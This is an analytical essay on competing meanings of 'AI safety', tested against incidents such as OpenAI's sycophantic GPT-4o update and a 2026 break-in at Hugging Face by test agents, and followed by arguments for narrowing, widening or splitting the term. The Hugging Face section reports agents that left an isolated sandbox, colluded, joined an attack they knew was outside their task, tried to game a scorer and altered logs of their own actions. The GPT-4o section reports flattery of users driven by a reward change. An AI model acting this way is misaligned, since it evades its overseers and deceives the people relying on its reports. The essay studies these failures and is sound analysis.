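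Without both, haste, cost or neglect is a better explanation.

Suppose a pharmacist warns a software company that its hospital chatbot may give wrong drug doses. Under the company's written plans, the safety team tests only for forbidden text, and the quality team tests only whether nurses like the answers. If patients get wrong doses, the problem was missed because neither team's definition of its job included checking doses. But if the quality team's plan did include dose tests and a manager cancelled them to meet a deadline, the problem was missed because the company rushed.

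The causes can also combine. For example, a company might define safety narrowly because broader tests cost more. In the cases below, a gap is "shown" if documents meet both conditions, "plausible" if they meet the first and partly meet the second, and "not shown" otherwise.

### Emotional harm from chatbots

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

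The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy. Alignment researchers would recognise the problem, because the model had become better at winning approval without becoming more helpful.

OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before the release:

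| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Results generally looked good |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users; also questions about suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

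The account meets the first condition. OpenAI staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its Model Spec discouraged it. Other researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the launch process.

It also largely meets the second. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm from malicious users, and a lonely person who asks for advice is not malicious. OpenAI also tested for some bad behaviour by the model itself, such as deception, but used the results more to track progress than to stop a launch. Some expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style.

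OpenAI's leaders heard the testers' doubts and released the update anyway because the trial users liked it. The doubts would probably have counted for more if the company had treated sycophancy as a safety problem, so the release seems to reflect a problem of definition as well as bad judgement. OpenAI writes that the need to value hands-on testing had "always been true" for high-level safety checks, and that it was now learning the same about a model's behaviour. It then promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, as other safety risks did, and began adding tests for sycophancy.

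All of this comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in saying it missed the problem rather than ignored a warning. But the company also admits that it overruled its testers, which makes its account more credible because it could have left that out.

The update was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain most of the harm that users and their families have since alleged. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven suits in California on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative" (Fortune, 2025). The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025), which helped bring the suits, blames a "hurried release" without proper testing. If the claim is true, OpenAI acted in haste, because it released the model after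 people at the company had recognised the danger.

State governments then sued OpenAI too. Florida filed in June 2026, with ten counts that include negligence and deceptive practices (PPC Land, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that ChatGPT can reinforce delusions, give dangerous medical advice and encourage users to harm themselves or others (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). They also accuse the company of misleading consumers about these risks.

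In reply, OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders, and a version for teenagers that limits content about self-harm and eating disorders. According to the company's figures, nearly nine in ten teenagers who use ChatGPT do so for learning, information or similar purposes, and teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

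The safeguards are relevant to the states' claims, but the average is a weak defence because the suits are about the teenagers who depend on the chatbot most. If 1 teenager in 100 spent five hours a day with it and the rest spent 11 minutes, the average would still be about 14 minutes.

Part of the dispute is about how much risk is tolerable. Sam Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, answered, "We refuse to accept that" (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*). They seem to understand each other, so a shared definition of "safety" would not settle the argument.

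The states combine several senses of "safety" in their lawsuits. Campbell (2026), in *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children*, notes that the suits also cover OpenAI's rogue agents, and Xinhua reports that some of the demands would restrict self-improving AI until a developer can show that it is aligned with human values. A court could order better protection for teenagers without restricting self-improving AI, because the two problems need quite different evidence.

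### Sexualised images made with Grok

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Grok posted many of the results publicly.

The harm was foreseeable because xAI owned X, a social network that had dealt for years with child exploitation and intimate images shared without consent.

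xAI's risk framework used the security and alignment senses of safety and left these images out, so this looks at first like a gap caused by the word.

But xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. The company had addressed the harm in a different document, as its competitors do. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks don't cover sexual images either, and their image generators did not cause an episode on this scale, so the omission alone cannot explain what happened with Grok. Weak safeguards and poor enforcement are better explanations.

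Companies mostly enforce usage policies after release. If xAI's launch review checked only the risks in the framework, it may be that nobody asked before release what the image editor would do with a photo of a stranger. No public document shows what the review checked.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking abilities in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

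METR concludes that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. Agents identified the attack as outside their assignment and still joined in. They also tried to change the records of their own actions, and succeeded in changing small parts in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. The exact figures are uncertain because METR's researchers had to use AI tools that they describe as often unreliable for much of the reading.

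The attack did not benefit the agents. They believed the scorer would check whether they had found the answer in the intended way, but OpenAI's version did not.

OpenAI's technical report covers the lessons for security and alignment in separate chapters. The security chapter calls for several independent barriers, so that one flaw cannot let an agent out on its own. The alignment chapter discusses cheating and the agents' refusal to give up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

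OpenAI's two accounts also show how it missed the warning signs:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.
- **27 June.** A security alert led responders to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July.** Responders investigated an outage that agents had caused, and then closed the weaknesses they found. The leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.
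- **7 July.** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **11–13 July.** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **19–20 July.** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it to the break-in.

Some of this supports the idea that different meanings of safety played a part. In May a team saw agents misbehaving, and in July the responders dealt with damage to a computer service. OpenAI writes that people had not yet understood the "broader containment and alignment implications". It has since clarified which teams must respond and who can stop a run, and it now sends alerts to both researchers and security engineers. This suggests the old division of duties was at least unclear.

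But nobody needs a theory of alignment to know that agents in an isolated test should not reach the internet. The responders in June already knew that the message board was connected to the test, yet the test continued. OpenAI used monitors to check models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most of its staff's coding agents, but not in these tests. The company estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Neglect or cost explains the missing monitors better than differing definitions of "safety" do.

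The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, argues that the attack resulted from neglect. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, calls it "entirely foreseeable" because, he says, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He blames a culture that puts growth before safety. In an August letter from several states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) had already objected that OpenAI failed to confirm that its environment was actually isolated.

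California also alleges that OpenAI misled the public. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during tests, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

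*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesman who objects that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. This may be a fair complaint about which company California chose to sue, but it weakens any claim that the harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's better defence is its finding that the agents combined previously unknown flaws in a sandbox the company had tested, although agents had already reached the internet in May.

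A state seeking penalties has a stronger case if it can prove neglect, while a company looks better if its teams honestly misunderstood what they saw. The documents partly support both explanations.

### Military use

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced the methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones, often under the same names. They call this "safety revisionism" and argue that it lowers the standard for military AI.

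Their model of good practice is Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear power engineer. Starr wanted technologists to estimate risks, and society to decide, through its representatives and regulators, how much risk to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 1 death a year for every 10,000 people, which Britain's safety regulator later also suggested for risks imposed on the public. The American military standard MIL-STD-882 defines acceptable risk, so an assessor can compare a system with a limit that somebody else has set.

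Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies' frameworks blur these two jobs. They give the example of Google DeepMind, which wrote of using a safety case to set a target for a model's robustness. Engineers set the limit first, as they did for the pressure vessel, and the safety case then has to show that the system meets it. If a company's staff write the safety case and also choose the limit, they can choose one that the model already meets.

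Using the same term for different things could cause harm. An official responsible for risk in a defence project may know safety cases from work on aircraft or submarines. If an AI company then offers a document it also calls a safety case, the official could approve a system that nobody has compared with a military limit.

Khlaaf and Myers West also warn that errors accumulate when one AI system feeds another. They cite reports that Israeli forces in Gaza used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted messages, despite evidence that such models perform poorly in Arabic, and that other systems helped choose targets. Suppose a chain has four steps, each right 90 per cent of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. If the mistakes are independent, the whole chain is right only this often:

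0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

A third of the results would be wrong, although 90 per cent might look like a respectable score for each step.

The danger was foreseeable. The US Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models have "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. The evidence that people missed the danger because they defined "safety" differently is much weaker. Khlaaf and Myers West's best example is Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group that worked on how to evaluate these models for defence. It assessed the models' capabilities and did not build on traditional safety practice. This shows that a Pentagon group used a looser method, but not that officials thought it complied with MIL-STD-882 or chose it because AI companies had changed the meaning of "safety".

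Khlaaf and Myers West also quote J.D. Vance, the American vice president, who said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. They point out that power plants are reliable partly because of safety engineering, and argue that Vance could dismiss safety because AI companies had separated the word from that tradition. But a politician who wanted fewer rules might have dismissed engineering safety too.

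The strongest reply to Khlaaf and Myers West is that company frameworks were never meant to replace military standards. Companies use them to assess whether a model could help somebody build a weapon or could escape its developer's control, risks that older standards mostly do not cover. Withdrawing the frameworks would not make any targeting system safer. Armies also have their own reasons to hurry, and Khlaaf and Myers West themselves put much of the blame on talk of an arms race with China.

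Defenders of capability tests can add that no established method gives a reliable failure rate for a general-purpose model. Khlaaf and Myers West would answer that the armed forces should therefore not use such a model to choose targets. They are right by the rules of safety engineering, which put the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the system. But that is a reason not to use the model, and it applies regardless of what the tests are called.

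### Verdicts

The suits over suicide and delusion have their own row because they concern much more than the April 2025 update.

| Case | Known or foreseeable? | Outside each team's duties? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | Largely; the safety tests that could block a release did not cover sycophancy | Shown |
| Suits over suicide and delusion | Yes, if the alleged warnings existed | The families allege haste and ignored warnings | Not shown |
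| Grok images | Yes | No; xAI's usage policy banned them | Not shown |
| Hugging Face break-in | Yes | Partly; duties were unclear, but staff also let a suspicious test continue | Plausible |
| Military use | Yes | No document shows officials accepting a company's "safety" in place of a military limit | Not shown |

The test is biased towards "not shown" because companies seldom publish their teams' duties. Only one gap passes it, and in that case the company had described its launch checks in detail. Records of xAI's launch review could change the verdict on Grok. OpenAI is still reviewing how it responded to the signs before the Hugging Face break-in, and California's suit may force it to hand over what its staff wrote in June, when they decided to let their test continue.

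## Should the word be narrowed, widened or split?

Of the previous chapter's five cases, only the GPT-4o update is clearly attributed to differing definitions in the documents, so a better definition of "safety" might not have prevented the other four. But the definition affects who gets research money, which experts legislators listen to, and what a customer can conclude from a certificate. Some writers therefore want to widen the word, while others would narrow it, split it into several terms or leave it loose.

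### Widen it to every harm

The philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue for a wide meaning in *What Is AI Safety?*. They count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. They ask which meaning would be most useful, whatever researchers mean at present, a method that philosophers call conceptual engineering. Their argument runs roughly like this:

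1. A good definition of the field should explain what its central research has in common, and should help people reduce harm from AI.
2. What this research has in common is the aim of reducing harm, and any narrower definition leaves some of it out.
3. A narrower definition also leads people to favour some projects for reasons other than how much harm they would prevent.
4. So the field should include all research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and nothing else.

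Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider two narrower definitions of AI safety. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems. But much of its central research, such as protecting models against hostile inputs, uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from. The other definition limits the field to the methods of safety engineering, which would exclude philosophical work on whether capable agents would seek power, and proposals to license very large models.

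They also worry about gatekeeping. Suppose two teams run almost identical experiments on a chatbot, but only one says its results will help control future systems. If AI safety means preventing future catastrophes, only that team is doing AI safety, so people who already worry about catastrophe decide who belongs in the field.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers on bias and on catastrophe to publish in the same places, and AI companies to stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. The links between the two communities are fragile. Roytburg and Miller found that 5 per cent of papers account for more than 85 per cent of the connections between them. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one community rose from 83.1 to 90.7 per cent. These findings support the call for more joint work, but they don't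 show that a shared name would produce any.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject the objection that the wide definition includes everything. They say it leaves out research on who should hold power over AI, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish. For example, research on making a hiring program less biased would be AI safety, but research on helping a rejected applicant challenge the decision might not be.

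A harder objection to answer is that a word covering every harm doesn't help anyone decide what to do. Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. The first would almost certainly prevent 20 deaths from wrong drug doses. The second would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people by one in a million, which saves 100 lives on average. If the true reduction is one in 100 million, it saves only one life on average. Both projects are AI safety, and the choice between them depends on the size of this reduction, which nobody can measure.

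Harding and Kirk-Giannini would accept this, because they want funders to compare projects on their merits. They suspect that work on catastrophes has no more merit than other work. But their definition doesn't settle how funders should spend their money, since a funder who disagreed with them about merit could adopt it and still spend everything on catastrophes.

Their claim that narrower fields would prevent less harm is also open to doubt. They compare those fields with a broad one whose members rank projects purely by how much harm each would prevent. Members of a real broad field might follow fashion, or waste time quarrelling with colleagues who share none of their methods. Hospitals have separate departments for cancer and heart disease, and this works as long as somebody makes sure each patient reaches the right one. A narrow field of AI safety could work too, if somebody else dealt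 with the harms it left out.

### Has the meaning already widened?

In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue that "safety" has undergone "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the gradual expansion of ideas related to harm. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant intentional, repeated aggression by a child against a less powerful one. The word later came to cover new settings, such as offices and the internet, and milder behaviour, including single or unintentional acts.

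Fearnley and Habli measure the change in "safety" against the engineers' definition, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. They choose it because many authors describe AI safety as an extension of safety engineering, standards such as IEC 61508 already use the definition, and engineers broadly agree on what it means.

They find that "safety" has expanded to cover injustice and human extinction. Their evidence includes a British government document that lists discrimination and influence on democracy among safety-relevant properties, and a statement by the European Network for AI Safety about protecting humanity from uncontrollable AI. They also find that the word has expanded to milder harms. Engineers already treated severe psychological injury as a safety issue and worried about cockpit displays that overload a pilot's attention, but researchers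 now propose safety tests for a chatbot's effects on its users' emotional wellbeing.

These documents show that many people use "safety" broadly today. They are weaker evidence that the meaning has changed, because most of them are recent and come from governments, AI researchers and campaigners, while the baseline they are compared with comes from engineers. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety. Comparing one community's documents from two dates would give better evidence.

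The engineering meaning of "safety" is also a doubtful starting point for communities that did not begin in engineering. eBay was using "trust and safety" for protection against fraud by 1999. Concern about extinction was among the original reasons for alignment research, so it can hardly be a later addition from outside.

People disagree about who changed the meaning of "AI safety". Albergotti (2024) writes in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that for most of the previous decade a small group had used the term for catastrophic risks, and that it then grew to cover bias and the diversity of AI-generated images. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, told him that the early research on safe algorithms had always defined safety broadly, and that Britain's AI Safety Institute was trying to narrow the definition.

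The engineers' definition is a reasonable starting point for AI in cars, factories and medical devices, where standards and regulators already rely on it. Applying it to the history of AI alignment, trust and safety, and security would mainly show how far those communities are from engineering.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the change is good overall, but they list two benefits. Assessors get a fuller picture of how different risks interact, and people who write safety cases have to state which harms they mean, because readers can no longer assume they mean injury. The second benefit depends on someone insisting that the harms be stated, since a company could also use the word's vagueness to avoid stating them.

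The costs they list include quarrels within the field, an unmanageable workload, and companies that present ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. The Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the Bletchley summit's declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". Fearnley and Habli warn that if everything is a safety issue, the word may become useless in practice.

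### Narrow it to what assessors can measure

Fearnley and Habli do take a side elsewhere. Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues (2025), in *Risk of What?*, a draft that Habli co-wrote, would extend the engineering sense to psychological harm and stop there:

1. To call a system safe, assessors must identify its risks, estimate them and judge whether they are acceptable.
2. Assessors can do this for physical harm, and could adapt their methods to psychological harm.
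3. They cannot do it for harm to whole societies, such as the erosion of democracy.
4. So "safe AI" should cover physical and psychological harm, and "ethical AI" should cover these as well as social, political and economic harm.

Fearnley and colleagues point to social media, where evidence of psychological harm led governments to write new rules for platforms. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". The word "use" matters because nobody can estimate the risk from a model without knowing who will use it and for what. Khlaaf wants a stricter vocabulary because customers may think a product has passed checks that nobody carried out if the company borrows terms that imply compliance with established safety practice.

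This argument is convincing for certificates, because nobody should sign one for a risk they cannot estimate. It is less convincing for deciding which harms matter, since a harm can be serious even if assessors have no method for estimating it. The boundary is also hard to maintain. A false story about a vaccine harms public debate, but it also causes physical harm if a reader believes it, refuses the vaccine and dies of the disease. Habli himself calls it counterproductive to consider safety in isolation from fairness.

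A narrow definition of safety may also reassure people it doesn't protect. Deepak P. (2024) warns in *AI Safety: Necessary, but insufficient and possibly problematic* that exploitative systems could gain a "veneer of safety". For example, the maker of a discriminatory hiring program could truthfully call it safe in the engineering sense, but most applicants would take the word to mean more. People who use a narrower definition therefore need to explain more of what it leaves out.

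### Split it into several terms

The definitions in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, by Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff, assign unintended harm to safety and deliberate attacks to security. Their case for keeping the terms apart has four steps:

1. Accidents and attacks need different tools, as a checksum and a secret key do.
2. Funders, regulators and managers choose tools and staff partly by what people call a problem.
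3. If accidents and attacks share a name, some of these choices will be wrong.
4. So each should have its own name.

A chatbot may give false medical advice because of gaps in its training data, in which case its developer needs better data and tests. If it gives the same advice because an attacker tricked it into ignoring its rules, the developer needs defences against the trick. Habli also separates accidents from malicious harm, but he mentions a case that fits neither, in which a surgeon cuts a patient intentionally and the expected benefit justifies the cut.

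Agents that act like adversaries have already shown that sorting harms by intention has limits. Lin, Sun and Shroff accept that a broad use of "AI safety" can be useful in public discussion and high-level policy. They would split the vocabulary but have safety and security experts design systems together. Zhao, who proposed separate Chinese words, also wants the two groups to work together.

Others would split the word by type of risk. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "having AIs not kill everyone" and making banks' AI systems lend fairly are different projects and need different names. The first could be called "existential safety", a term some alignment researchers already use. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, recommends naming the concern directly, so that someone worried about deepfakes says "deepfakes".

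Albergotti's own argument is political. In March 2024, he feared that efforts to stop biological weapons would suffer if people associated them with arguments about ethnic diversity in AI images. Less than a year later, the British government distanced its institute from arguments about bias and speech. But the institute dropped its work on bias and kept its work on weapons, so the work Albergotti wanted to protect did not suffer in this case.

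He also asks readers to imagine America's workplace safety regulator having to prevent discrimination and retrain workers who had lost their jobs. In the United States, a separate agency handles workplace discrimination. This division works because each agency has legal duties and staff, which a new term for AI bias would not create. Splitting the word without assigning the duties could open the kind of gap that let the GPT-4o update through.

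Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever it is called, because it would obscure what large and small harms have in common. Their argument counts more against separate fields than against separate words, since one field can use different words for different harms, as medicine does for diseases.

### Keep it loose

Wang thinks disagreement about "safety" can be useful. The idea of a boundary object comes from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher James Griesemer, who found that groups can cooperate without consensus if they organise their work around certain shared objects. As an argument for keeping the word loose, it goes like this:

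1. The communities that work on AI do not agree on what safety means, and are unlikely to agree soon.
2. They still have to make some decisions together.
3. A loose word lets them begin, and lets people who were left out challenge how others use it.
4. So nobody should fix a single definition for everyone.

Wang's example of such a challenge is a question Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, asked at the time of the Bletchley summit. If an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfake photographs, she said, "is that not existential for her?" Under a definition limited to human extinction, the answer would be no, with no room for debate.

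But Wang also shows how a loosely defined word can hide a disagreement. American limits on chip exports to China are mostly about competition. People who worry about extinction may still support them as a safety measure, because they slow the spread of powerful AI. Yet the resulting tension between the two countries might make a catastrophe more likely. Wang writes that such trade-offs "vanish" when everybody calls the policy safety.

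The theory has a further problem. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026) reports that Star worried people were applying "boundary object" to anything with more than one interpretation. Wang would therefore need to show not only that "safety" has several meanings, but also that the word helped groups do something together that they could not have done otherwise. President Biden's executive order offers some support, since it fitted several groups' concerns into one document.

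A loose definition of safety is most useful when people are setting an agenda. If the organisers of a summit define the word too broadly, the worst result is probably a few irrelevant speeches, whereas a narrow definition may exclude someone who knows about a neglected danger. A loose definition is most harmful in certification and liability, where people rely on the word when they buy a product or decide who pays for an injury.

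Suppose there is a good test for each of the four senses of "safe", that 80 per cent of school chatbots pass each test, and that passing one makes a chatbot no more likely to pass another. Only 41 per cent would pass all four tests, but more than 99 per cent would pass at least one. If "safe" can mean any of the four, nearly every seller could use it truthfully. In reality, chatbots that pass one test would probably be more likely to pass the others, so the gap between the two figures would be smaller.

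*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, defines safety broadly, as the absence of harm to people or the environment, but says each sector needs its own thresholds for acceptable risk. People could then use the broad definition to discuss AI safety in general, but would need exact terms to certify a product for hospitals or schools.

### "This model is safe for schools"

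Suppose a company says this to a head teacher. Each position would require it to add something different.

| Position | What the company has to add |
|---|---|
| Narrow | The product, the pupils' ages, the task and the supervision; the estimated risk of physical or psychological harm, and who judged it acceptable |
| Wide | Every kind of harm it considered, including bias, loss of privacy and weaker learning, and how it weighed them against each other |
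| Split | Separate claims about accidents and attacks, and about any other risk that has its own name |
| Loose | Nothing at a first meeting; before a sale, whose safety it means and what evidence it has |

Under the narrow position, a safety claim cannot be about a model alone, because the same model could power a maths tutor in a supervised lesson or a companion that a lonely pupil talks to all night. The wide position extends Harding and Kirk-Giannini's idea to products, since they define a field of research and do not say when a product is safe. Under the split, a 14-year-old who jailbreaks the tutor as a joke is an attacker, so the claim about attacks has to cover pupils as well as criminals.

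England's Department for Education has set out what "safe" should mean here. Its product safety standards, *Generative AI*, updated in January 2026, are close to the wide position. Under them, products for pupils should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, alert staff if a pupil seems to be in danger, and resist jailbreaks. They should also give hints before full answers and avoid phrases such as "You can trust me" that could make a pupil emotionally dependent. These standards are a good reply to the objection that a wide definition guides no one, because they are specific enough for a developer to work from.

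They also show that a wide list can leave the acceptable failure rate unsettled. Filters must work "effectively and reliably", but the department does not say how often they may fail. If 1,000 pupils each send 20 messages a day for 190 school days, they send 3.8 million messages a year. A filter that lets harmful content through once in 100,000 messages would fail 38 times in that year. An engineer would ask who decided whether 38 failures were tolerable.

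Some of the requirements also conflict. Records of pupils' messages help staff notice a child who mentions self-harm, but they also contain private information that someone could steal. A product that trains on pupils' essays without permission fails the standards, although a parent who heard only that it was "not safe" would probably imagine something worse.

The company could make a more useful claim without the word: "In supervised maths lessons for 11- to 14-year-olds, our tutor let harmful content through in 2 of 200,000 test messages. People trying to jailbreak it succeeded in 3 of 500 attempts. We have not tested whether pupils become dependent on it." The head teacher might still refuse to buy the tutor, but would know which part of the claim to dispute.
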